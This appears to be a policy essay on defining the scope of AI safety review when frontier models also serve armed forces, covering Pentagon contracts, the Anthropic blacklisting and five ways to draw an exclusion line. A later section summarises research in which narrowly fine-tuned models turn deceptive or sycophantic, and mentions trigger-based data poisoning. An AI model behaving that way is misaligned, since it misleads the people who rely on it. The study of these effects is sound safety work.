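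Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that the Pentagon had also asked OpenAI, in a contract document labelled P00003, for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that the signed contract contained the phrase. An OpenAI spokesperson said the document was an earlier draft, the company had rejected the wording, and the department had agreed to remove it.

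The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, but hours later told the reporters to disregard that confirmation while the department looked into it. A separate paper, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded P00003 that day, but does not show which wording it accepted. The safest reading is that the Pentagon asked for the clause, but nobody has shown that OpenAI agreed to it.

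The request matters to a drafter either way, because safety testers measure refusals, among other things. If a government buys a version that refuses less often, the test results for the public version no longer apply to it.

### Networks and computing sites

The Pentagon runs commercial models on unclassified and classified systems. Its unclassified portal, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 and is meant for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the models there are cleared for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data.

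| Developer | GenAI.mil | Classified networks |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini, from December 2025 | Agreement in 2026 |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Mil, from August 2026 | Agreement in February 2026 |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Grok, from August 2026 | Agreement in 2026 |
| Anthropic | Planned, then dropped | In use until the Pentagon began removing it in 2026 |

Much of the work on GenAI.mil is office work. ChatGPT Mil is intended for planning, policy, logistics and administration, and one of its uses is filling in travel forms. A rule that excluded everything sold to a defence ministry would therefore exclude routine office work. The military portal is also not always ahead of the public product. In Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026), an official complained that they could not build agents on GenAI.mil, and said that 20 minutes with a personal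 Claude subscription at home equalled four hours on government systems.

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies to put AI on its classified networks, which carry the more sensitive work. The German broadcaster DW listed the companies as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection, a startup that makes open-source models. Nvidia and Amazon are better known for chips and cloud computing than for models, so an inventory limited to model developers would leave out part of the supply chain. OpenAI's and xAI's models also run in the Maven Smart System, software from the defence contractor Palantir that the military uses to analyse intelligence and find targets.

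Amazon, Microsoft and Google operate closed cloud services for classified work, so a military copy of a model can sit in a different building from the public one. This resembles the nuclear arrangement, in which submarine reactors and power stations were kept separate. But developers train their base models in commercial data centres and only afterwards put a copy on a closed service.

The California court found, on undisputed evidence, that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a Claude model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The company also cannot patch the model like ordinary software, because changing it means training a new model and replacing the old one completely. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new model before approving it for use. If a civil safety review found a fault in the base model, the developer could correct its public service quickly, while the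 military copy would keep the fault until the Pentagon accepted a replacement.

### Staff

OpenAI's contract amendment of 27 February 2026 provides for company engineers to work inside the military and help officials install and use OpenAI's models. The Intercept quoted a clause that allows the engineers to go to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American military operations in a region or field.

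A company also needs a facility clearance to support classified projects, and each employee who works on them needs a personal clearance. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance from the Pentagon's security agency after 18 months of vetting.

Other ties are through individuals. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency (NSA), joined OpenAI's board in 2024. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as reserve lieutenant colonels, including OpenAI's chief product officer and Meta's chief technology officer.

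Embedded and cleared staff can carry knowledge between classified and unclassified work even when the computers are kept separate, but secrecy law limits what they may share. An engineer who sees a model fail on a classified network may not be free to describe the failure to colleagues who lack clearance, even if those colleagues maintain a public version with the same fault. A reviewer with a list of these staff would at least know who might have such knowledge.

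### Contract terms and the Anthropic dispute

A developer can also limit by contract what a military customer does with its model. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed many uses but barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The company had no technical means of enforcing either limit and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

The dispute over those two restrictions began in autumn 2025, when the parties discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every Pentagon contract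 for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage or spy on military systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the second implied that the military could not do without the company he was threatening to label a danger.

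Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The orders also affected agencies outside the armed forces. The NRC, a civil regulator, turned down a request to authorise a Claude model, and the agency that maintains the country's nuclear warheads told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's AI.

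The Pentagon made the designation formal in early March, under two laws. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letter, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because challenges under the two laws go to different courts.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the California court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it due process. She struck down the designation under the first law and blocked both Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. A week later, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, according to *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026).

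The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result in the case under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

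The two courts were partly addressing different risks. Judge Lin relied on evidence that nobody at Anthropic can interfere with a deployed model. That answers the fear of a remote switch, but it does not fully answer Judge Katsas's concern, because a model's training can lead it to refuse a task without anyone intervening. Engineers are better placed than courts to find out how often this happens, by testing the military version.

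On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Clearinghouse's litigation record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, listed the case as still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the second law remains in force for now.

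Michael told reporters in September that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work from Claude to other models, and that he expected to finish that month. He also said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, whatever the merits of the dispute. Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. The California court cited news reports that the NSA, itself part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying the company's newer Mythos model in April. A developer can therefore be barred from a country's military contracts and still supply one of its intelligence agencies, so an inventory should list agencies separately.

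OpenAI says that its agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes automated decisions and directing autonomous weapons. Outsiders cannot check how far those limits go, because the government redacted the whole "System Oversight" section of the February amendment. The released documents on Google and xAI have no such section, but their contracts for classified networks may have one. The Intercept was still waiting for those contracts.

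Terms of use can also contain safety findings. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons rested partly on its own training and testing of Claude, the kind of evidence a safety reviewer looks for. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a developer that turns such evidence into a contractual limit risks losing its military business. That gives developers a reason to keep their doubts out of contracts, and perhaps to avoid writing them down at all.

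### Who in government reviews the models

In the United States, some officials who review frontier models work for the departments that use them. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up a classified process for benchmarking AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. The process sets the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting White House officials, the civilian cybersecurity agency and others in the Pentagon.

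The order also provides for a voluntary framework in which a developer may ask the government whether a model is covered and, if it is, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. Because the benchmarks measure only cyber capabilities, a model dangerous in other ways could fall below the threshold.

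Few people outside government know how the framework works. According to Semafor, officials finished it by the 1 August deadline and briefed companies a few days later. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it and would share the details only with selected companies. In September a group of AI policy advocates asked the president to release it, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

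The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian body in the Commerce Department, also leads evaluations of early versions of models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, under agreements described in GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Under the June order, though, the Commerce Department has only a consulting role in designing the classified process, which the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security carry out.

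On 29 September the White House announced a voluntary accord with AI companies and another executive order, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the accord. Days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. It reports to the president and his chief of staff, and its job is to keep America in the lead and to protect the public, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

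The task force has since pressed the companies on safety. In early December the six signatories agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

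Emil Michael is one of three vice chairs of the task force, which agreed on safety deadlines with Anthropic. His department buys the models, and he negotiated with Anthropic over its terms of use. He also wrote the four-page memorandum that, according to Judge Lin, contains the government's entire rationale for the measures against the company.

There is a case for involving military and intelligence officials, who have clearances, know what a capable attacker could do with a model, and can compare its public and classified versions. But they have an interest in getting strong models quickly and with few refusals. At Watts Bar, by contrast, the buyer of the tritium does not judge the plant's safety. An international reviewer who is offered American test results should ask which agency produced them and whether that agency also uses the model.

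### China

China's government openly seeks to combine civil and military technology. Xi Jinping raised "military-civil fusion" to a national strategy in 2015, and a commission he chairs has overseen it since 2017. The policy encourages the armed forces to buy from private firms and helps useful technology move between the two. A 2017 law also requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. A duty to help if asked is different from a contract to supply a product, so an inventory should not adopt the conclusion of some American officials that every Chinese developer is in effect military.

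Procurement notices give a more precise picture. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, examined 343 contracts for AI equipment that the Chinese military awarded in 2020 and identified 273 suppliers, most of them private companies. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), their colleagues McFaul, Bresnick and Chou examined 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. Of the 1,560 organisations that had won contracts, 338 had won two or more. State-owned defence groups were still prominent, but most of the repeat winners came from outside the traditional defence industry.

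Those counts cover AI of every kind, including image recognition and drone software, so they say little about frontier models. They also leave out secret purchases. The evidence on particular frontier developers is thinner and often comes from the US government:

- **DeepSeek.** Reuters found a dozen Chinese military tenders in 2025 that mentioned its models, against one that mentioned Qwen, made by Alibaba. An American official told the agency that DeepSeek was willingly helping China's military and intelligence services, but gave little evidence in public.
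- **Zhipu.** The US Commerce Department restricted exports to the company in January 2025, saying that it was advancing China's military modernisation. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis.
- **Tencent and Alibaba.** The Pentagon put Tencent on its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025, and a White House memo later that year accused Alibaba of helping the Chinese military. Both companies denied the claims.

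A tender that names DeepSeek does not show that DeepSeek sold anything, because the company publishes its model weights and an army can download them and hire another firm to adapt them. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool for military intelligence on Llama, an open model from the American developer Meta, although Llama's licence prohibited military use. A developer with no defence contracts may still have its models in military service, and may not know it.

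The reviewing body in China looks more civilian, at least on paper. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, registers generative AI services under rules in force since August 2023. The rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a model built only for the armed forces would fall outside them.

### Britain and France

Britain's best-known frontier developer, Google DeepMind, is based in London but belongs to an American company, and the Pentagon's agreements with Google cover DeepMind's Gemini models. Britain's Ministry of Defence awarded Google Cloud a £400 million contract for a secure cloud service in 2025. The government's main testing body, the AI Security Institute, belongs to the civilian science department and works with the defence ministry's research laboratory. *The Guardian* reported in 2025 that Faculty, a British company that had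 tested models for the institute, had experience of developing AI for military drones. A scope clause that covers only developers would therefore miss any military ties among the reviewing body's contractors.

Mistral, a French frontier developer, announced a partnership in 2025 with Helsing, a German defence company, to develop AI for military use. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral that gives the services access to the company's models on infrastructure under French control. The agreement also covers the Atomic Energy Commission, the warhead maker in the Civaux plan. The French institute for evaluating AI models, created in 2025, brings together several state research and security bodies. The prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security steers it jointly with the economy ministry.

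### What outsiders can see

Governments and companies usually announce large contracts, and press releases include the names of military versions and portals. The names of the officials in charge of review are public too. In China, unclassified tenders show what military units want to buy, though not always who supplies it.

Beyond that, outsiders depend on chance disclosures. Claude Gov's monitoring arrangements became public because Anthropic sued the Pentagon, and the information-sharing clauses became public because a news site also sued it. No comparable disclosure exists for the Chinese, British or French contracts, so the longer American list may only reflect more litigation. A drafter who counted known ties would penalise the developers about which the most is known.

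Some ties remain hidden even in the American case. The government has redacted the newer items it is buying under the 2025 agreements, and the NSA's benchmarks are classified. No public document traces a military version through each stage of training to its base model, but a developer could compile such a record from its own files and show it to a reviewer in confidence.

A developer may not know how armed forces use its models. Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed schoolchildren on the first day of the war with Iran, he said he did not know. A reviewer who needs that information would have to ask the armed forces.

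## Choosing where to draw the line: company, site, training run, model version or use

Once a drafter has an inventory of a developer's military work, they must decide whether to exclude the whole company from review or only certain data centres, training runs, model versions or model uses.

### Detection and disclosure

Arms control research offers the most useful account of why some technologies are easier to divide than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) note that nearly every military technology has some civilian use, so calling a technology "dual use" explains little. They use two variables instead.

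*Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on the technology's physical features, how far its military and civilian development overlap, how armed forces and civilians deploy it, and how fast an owner could convert it from one use to the other. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like civilian ones. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. It tends to rise as each extra unit gets cheaper.

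Inspectors have to look closely to detect cheating when distinguishability is low, and a close look discloses more when integration is high, because the same technology sits inside other weapons and products, and often next to them. States can usually cope with one of these problems. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited warships without inspections, because foreign intelligence services could see a warship's guns and armour. Nuclear technology, by contrast, is low in both distinguishability and integration. The same plant can make fuel for power stations or for bombs, but an inspector inside it learns little about the rest of a country's forces. In 1967 West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage, but they mentioned no security risk beyond the civil nuclear programme.

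Technologies with both problems fall into what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone", where states need intrusive inspections that are too risky to allow. Among the 24 technologies they studied, agreements failed for almost every one in this zone, including drones, cyber weapons and space systems. In 1984, the Reagan administration cited both problems when it told Congress why it opposed a full ban on anti-satellite weapons. It said that nobody could verify a ban because some satellites built for other missions could also attack, and that inspecting satellites could disclose too much.

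Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone as well. They expect military AI systems to look like civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the code, and they expect both armies and economies to use AI for almost everything.

That conclusion is about treaties that limit weapons. Safety reviewers have an easier job because they examine only what is in scope and do not have to prove that a state has no secret military model. Low distinguishability still causes trouble, but a safety reviewer working under a military exclusion has to worry about civilian work passing as military, whereas an arms inspector worries about the reverse. The disclosure problem remains just as bad. India's reactors, which are open to safety questions but closed to safeguards, suggest that governments can sometimes tolerate it.

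### Are civil and military AI inseparable?

In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a working paper on coordination failures, Dasdan (2025) calls AI research and development "completely inseparable between civilian and military applications" because the same models, training techniques and hardware serve both. Dasdan concludes that nobody could restrict military AI while permitting civilian AI.

This is right about base models, since nobody can point to the weights that do the military work, but less right about what developers do next. Dasdan describes the two as "identical technologies with different deployment contexts", and a scope clause can specify a deployment context. Developers also know which customers get which safeguards and monitoring. Claude Gov has weaker monitoring than the commercial Claude, and Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported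 that OpenAI, Google and xAI had lifted their ordinary safeguards on the military's unclassified systems.

Some military AI also has little in common with a chatbot. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) describes models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, which the Ukrainian military runs on modest hardware. It also describes a Chinese dataset for training a program to spot radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. A program trained on that dataset is military from the start, but it would be far too small to count as a frontier model. A frontier review would therefore leave out this program, and most of the other military AI that is easiest to separate, without needing a military exclusion.

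### An invented developer

In an invented example, a developer uses 100 units of computing power (compute) on a base model and 15 on adapting it for the public. It uses 2 more on a defence version trained in its ordinary commercial data centre and 1 on a version trained on classified data in a government-approved data centre, for a total of 118.

A clause that excludes the last two versions leaves 115 of the 118 units, or 97 per cent, in review. A government could truthfully announce that figure even though no reviewer had seen a military version. The figure is high because adapting a model takes little compute, but compute does not measure how much harm the adapted version could do. India's offer of 14 reactors out of 22 had the same weakness.

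### Company

The simplest rule would exclude any developer with a military customer. It would remove all 118 units in the example from review. In practice, it would also exclude OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which all have agreements covering the Pentagon's classified networks, and Mistral in France.

If the line were drawn at the company, outsiders could check it more easily than the alternatives by looking for announced contracts. But a developer could escape review by selling a defence ministry one small licence. The scope of review would also change with events unrelated to safety. Anthropic would have been exempt in 2025 as a Pentagon contractor. After it was blacklisted in 2026, lawyers could have argued over whether the NSA's use of its Mythos model was enough to keep it exempt.

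Dividing nuclear plants by operator worked because separate organisations usually ran the civil and military ones. An AI developer could copy this by setting up a defence subsidiary. Reviewers would then know which staff and offices were excluded from review, but the subsidiary would still get its model weights from the parent company.

### Site

A site rule would exclude data centres approved for classified work from review but cover the commercial ones, where developers train their base models. In the example, review would cover the training of 117 units, including the defence version, but not the closed network on which the military later runs that version.

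This rule deals with part of the disclosure problem, because inspectors never enter a building that holds secrets. States have restricted inspections by location before. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe allowed on-site inspections to verify limits on weapons such as combat aircraft and armoured vehicles, but restricted where and when inspectors could go.

The rule may also come to match a real boundary between military and commercial versions of a model. In March 2026 The Decoder, citing MIT Technology Review, reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions on classified data. Until then, models could be used on such data but not trained on it. A copy of the commercial model would go into an accredited data centre, which company staff would need security clearance to enter, and the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data.

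But a developer can copy a model into an excluded building without removing it from the reviewed one. An outsider can find out where a data centre is and who owns it, but not which models run inside. The bigger risk is that a developer might train its next base model in an approved data centre, perhaps for a good reason such as protecting the weights from theft. That would take 100 units out of review at once. A site rule is safe only if a second clause keeps the base model in review wherever the developer trains it.

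### Training run

A line drawn by training run depends on what the developer did to the model and for whom. The clause could exclude runs that a developer carries out for a defence customer or on classified data. The main training run serves everyone, so it would stay under review, and reviewers could ask about its data, its test results and the decisions made during it. In the example, 115 units remain under review.

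Outsiders have some chance of noticing a main training run because it is so large, although Dasdan thinks developers could hide even a run of that size. Outsiders could not pick out a run of one or two units from a developer's everyday experiments, so reviewers would depend on the developer's own logs.

The clause would need to specify what happens when military data enters the main training run. Fortune (2026) reported that ChatGPT Mil keeps its data within its own environment and does not use it for training. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements, however, allow military test data to help refine frontier models. If a single classified test set made the whole run count as military, the base model would be exempt from review.

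Some drafters may want to define training runs by size, since compute is easy to count. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) objected to the threshold of 10^26 operations in a 2023 American order because almost no existing model reached it, so current military uses escaped the order's reporting rules. Any threshold set for base models would also miss a defence version that took 2 units to train. A drafter can fix this by including the 100 units used to train the base model, which brings the defence version's total to 102.

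Counting compute cannot fix a larger gap, which is that much of what sets a military version apart involves no training. If a developer removes a filter from the public model and connects the model to a new tool, there is no training run to include or exclude.

### Model version

Drawing the line by model version closes that gap, provided the clause defines a version as the weights together with the standing instructions, filters, tools and monitoring. The clause would exclude versions supplied only to armed forces or intelligence services. In the example, 115 units again stay in review, but a public model with its filter removed now counts as a separate version and must qualify for exclusion on its own.

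Because of the word "only", this rule keeps a version supplied to civilian bodies in review even if the armed forces also use it. Anthropic, for example, offered Claude Gov to American courts and to Congress as well as to defence agencies.

The review would not cover anything specific to the defence versions, including how often they refuse requests and what they can connect to. To check the boundary, reviewers could ask for a register of versions that shows what each was made from, who receives it, and a digital fingerprint of its weights (a short code computed from the file, which changes if the file does). With access to a model's files, they could then confirm that it was the one listed, but they could not prove that the register was complete.

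False military labels are mainly a concern when applied to something that civilians use. If a developer sold its public model to an army under a military name and excluded that version from review, reviewers would still have the same model in its public form.

### Use

Drawing the line by use would keep every model in scope and exclude only certain uses. The best precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its drafters also had to deal with materials that have both civilian and military uses, since many ordinary industrial chemicals can kill.

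Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, as published by the treaty's oversight body, the OPCW, therefore defines a chemical weapon by purpose. Toxic chemicals and their ingredients are weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the exception applies only if "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Intentions are easy to misstate, but the condition on types and quantities gives inspectors something to measure. A factory that claims to make pesticide but holds ten times the ingredients it needs would need to explain the excess.

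Two features are worth borrowing. First, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its purpose is permitted, so chemicals are covered by default. Second, the permitted purposes are military as well as civil. They include protection against chemical weapons and military uses that do not depend on toxicity, so an army can use a poisonous rocket fuel.

A scope clause for AI could follow the same pattern and keep every use in review unless it is on a short list of exempt uses, such as choosing targets or analysing secret intelligence. That would keep much military work in review. Fortune reported that the vast majority of it is unclassified and is routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting. In the example, the defence version would stay in review for its office work, and only the classified version would leave, if all its uses were on the list.

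The measurable half of the chemical test does not transfer well to AI. A chemical weapon needs a certain amount of chemical, whereas the same copy of a model can process payroll and suggest targets. Under the Convention, a plant that makes a listed chemical as an unavoidable by-product does not count as a weapons facility if the by-product is no more than 3 per cent of its output and the plant is open to inspection. The two military versions in the example took 2.5 per cent of the compute, so they would pass a similar test based on compute, even though they might be the most dangerous things the developer makes.

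The "types" part of the test is more promising, because the tools and data connected to a model are some evidence of its purpose. A model linked to targeting software, for example, is probably not used for administrative work. But those connections are on the military's own network, where outsiders cannot see them, and Anthropic could not see them either.

Drafters should also be careful about which definition of military use they borrow. Gupta and Reddie propose that an AI system is weaponised if someone intentionally uses it to cause harm or if it has the "objective immediate capability" to do so. This may suit export controls, which are meant to catch dangerous systems. But including the second condition in an exclusion clause would be a serious mistake. A public model that could find unknown flaws in software would count as weaponised and be excluded from review because of the ability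 that reviewers most need to examine.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that for technologies in the dead zone, states might do better to govern behaviour than capabilities, by watching the effects of what others do. A review of uses could do this by investigating accidents. They admit that under this approach nobody can respond until the damage is done.

### The five lines compared

| Line | In review, in the example | What escapes | What an outsider could check |
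|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 0 of 118 units | Every model from a developer with a military customer | Announced contracts |
| Site | 117 of 118 | Anything in an approved data centre, possibly including a future base model | Location and owner, but not what runs inside |
| Training run | 115 of 118 | Runs for defence customers, and changes that involve no training | Perhaps the largest runs; otherwise the developer's logs |
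| Model version | 115 of 118 | Everything peculiar to defence versions | Models in review against a register, though not whether the register is complete |
| Use | 117 of 118 | The listed uses, whichever version serves them | Almost nothing on a closed network |

Model version is the best of the five places to draw the line for a general rule, because developers already track what they deliver to whom and the rule does not require anyone to see inside a military network. The rule must also keep the base model in review, whoever else uses it, and should exclude a version only if its customers use it for something on a short list of military purposes. This last condition would rest largely on the government's word, but the government would at least have to claim that an assistant for travel forms served one of those purposes before excluding it.

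### Building separate military models

Khlaaf and colleagues suggest avoiding the shared base model altogether, for reasons of military security rather than safety review. Developers train commercial models on text from the web and ratings from many human workers, and nobody can fully trace where this data came from. An adversary could plant text that trains a model to misbehave in response to a certain trigger. Adversaries can also practise on the public model, because inputs that defeat one model's safeguards often work on others, and fine-tuning does not reliably block those inputs. Armed forces normally demand a record of every component in a critical system, which developers cannot provide for commercial models.

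They also worry that a model trained on civilians' personal data could help any state that obtains the model to watch or target those people.

They conclude that it may be necessary to insulate military AI from commercial models, and they ask governments to assess whether purely military models are feasible. They concede that such models would still make mistakes and that attackers could extract information from their outputs.

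Separate models would give a drafter the same convenience as the nuclear arrangement, because reviewers could examine the civilian model in full and learn little about the military one. *Mind the Gap* does not estimate how much this would add to a developer's total, but the invented developer gives a rough idea. A second base model for the military would add 100 units, raising the total from 118 to 218, or by 85 per cent. The share in review would fall from 97 to 53 per cent, although reviewers would be examining the same models as before.

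The expense would also recur, because a purely military model would have to keep pace with commercial ones. Emil Michael of the Pentagon told reporters, including Vincent, that the leading developer changes every month and maybe every week, and that the military would be worse off with a model that had not kept up. Using a separate model would also reduce safety, because a fault that civilian reviewers found in a commercial model would no longer serve as a warning about the military's. The Pentagon's plan for classified training starts from copies of commercial models, so base models will probably be shared for now.

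### What a review of the base model says about its versions

If the base model is shared and stays in review, how much do reviewers learn about the versions they cannot see?

Reviewers who examine a base model learn a good deal about the capabilities of a defence version fine-tuned from it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on thirteen narrow datasets, including insecure computer code and incorrect financial advice, and tested the 104 resulting models on science questions, arithmetic and following instructions. On average, six of the eight stayed within 1.7 percentage points of their starting scores, and the other two lost 5.9 and 6.7 points. If a base model can help to write malware, a reviewer should assume that the defence version can too, and better tools might make the defence version more capable.

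Behaviour is harder to predict, because narrow fine-tuning can change a model far outside the subject of the training. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect, known as emergent misalignment, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), after 6,000 examples the model began praising dictators and recommending crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. Its answers were misaligned 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 per cent of the time on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, so the apparent intention behind the examples seems to have mattered more than the code.

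Domingues and colleagues measured the effect more systematically. They used 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, among them deception, dangerous content and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and they left out items on the same subject as the fine-tuning. For twelve of the datasets they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls hardly changed. If *r* is the rate of a bad behaviour before fine-tuning and *r′* the rate afterwards, their score for the change is

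(*r′* − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

A score of 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. A rise from 20 to 60 per cent, for example, scores 0.5.

Ministral-3-14B scored an average of 0.565 across all the datasets and behaviours, Llama-3.3-70B 0.306, Gemma-4-31B 0.079 and Qwen3.8-27B 0.001. Model size did not explain the differences. The fine-tuning method may partly explain the Qwen result, because it left much of that model's unusual network unchanged. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a separate experiment in which training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent.

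Refusal rates were a poor measure of these changes. The average refusal rate moved by between −6.3 and +3.8 percentage points, even in models whose other behaviour had become much worse. A defence ministry could therefore truthfully report that its version refuses about as often as the public one, even though its version might deceive users more. Single overall scores can also mislead. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical results on the usual eight-question test, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

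A buyer may also want fewer refusals, as the Pentagon did when it approached OpenAI. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) found that refusals could fall sharply with little loss of performance on other military tasks. Monitoring and tools do not automatically carry over from one version to another either, because the developer or the customer sets them up separately for each.

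The fine-tuning results support only limited conclusions. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. Models had seemed to recover quickly when retrained on good examples, but most of that recovery vanished once the researchers controlled for answer length. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once and used other AI models as judges. They also deliberately chose datasets that cause misalignment, so an army that fine-tunes a model on maintenance manuals may not see the same effect.

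Domingues and colleagues began their experiments with models already trained to follow instructions, which are closer to a public version than to a raw base model. Their results are a reason for reviewers to examine the public version as well as the base model, and to treat neither as a stand-in for the defence version.

Reviewers could still find out how easily a base model becomes misaligned when fine-tuned. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterwards. The study of persona subspaces traced emergent misalignment to a pattern already present in the model, and suppressing that pattern during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Rao and colleagues found that some other internal signs of misalignment did not track behaviour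 consistently, so relying on such measurements alone would be premature.

A more direct test would be to fine-tune copies of the base model on a range of unclassified datasets that resemble military work, and measure how far their behaviour shifts. A score near Ministral's would be a reason to examine every version closely, including the excluded ones. The test would not require access to anything secret, but it would not cover the defence version's tools or monitoring, which someone with clearance would still have to examine.

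### What the review reveals about the military version

The more a base model has in common with its military version, the more a review of one reveals about the other. This helps safety, but it also gives security services a reason to object, which is the disclosure problem Vaynman and Volpe describe. If reviewers publish a way to bypass the public model's safeguards, an adversary can try it on the military version, which may also stay vulnerable for longer because it takes longer to replace.

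The objection is weaker for anything an ordinary user could find out, because adversaries can already open an account and probe the public version, or examine the model itself if the developer publishes the weights. It is much stronger for things only reviewers would see, such as the training data, an unreleased model, or a detailed account of an unfixed fault. A security service could reasonably ask reviewers to hold back such a finding until the military has replaced its copy. Its case for keeping the base model out of review is weaker, because the fault would still be there and an adversary might find it first.

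## Writing the exclusion into a law or treaty

If a company sells the same AI model to banks, hospitals and an army, the wording of the exclusion clause may determine whether it has extensive obligations to a safety regulator for that model or none. A clause that excludes models used "exclusively for military purposes" keeps the shared model under the rules, while one that excludes models "relating to national defence" could let a government exempt it. If the text never mentions defence, a court may have to decide, and the EU's highest court has twice ruled against the reviewers.

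### "Exclusively" in the EU AI Act

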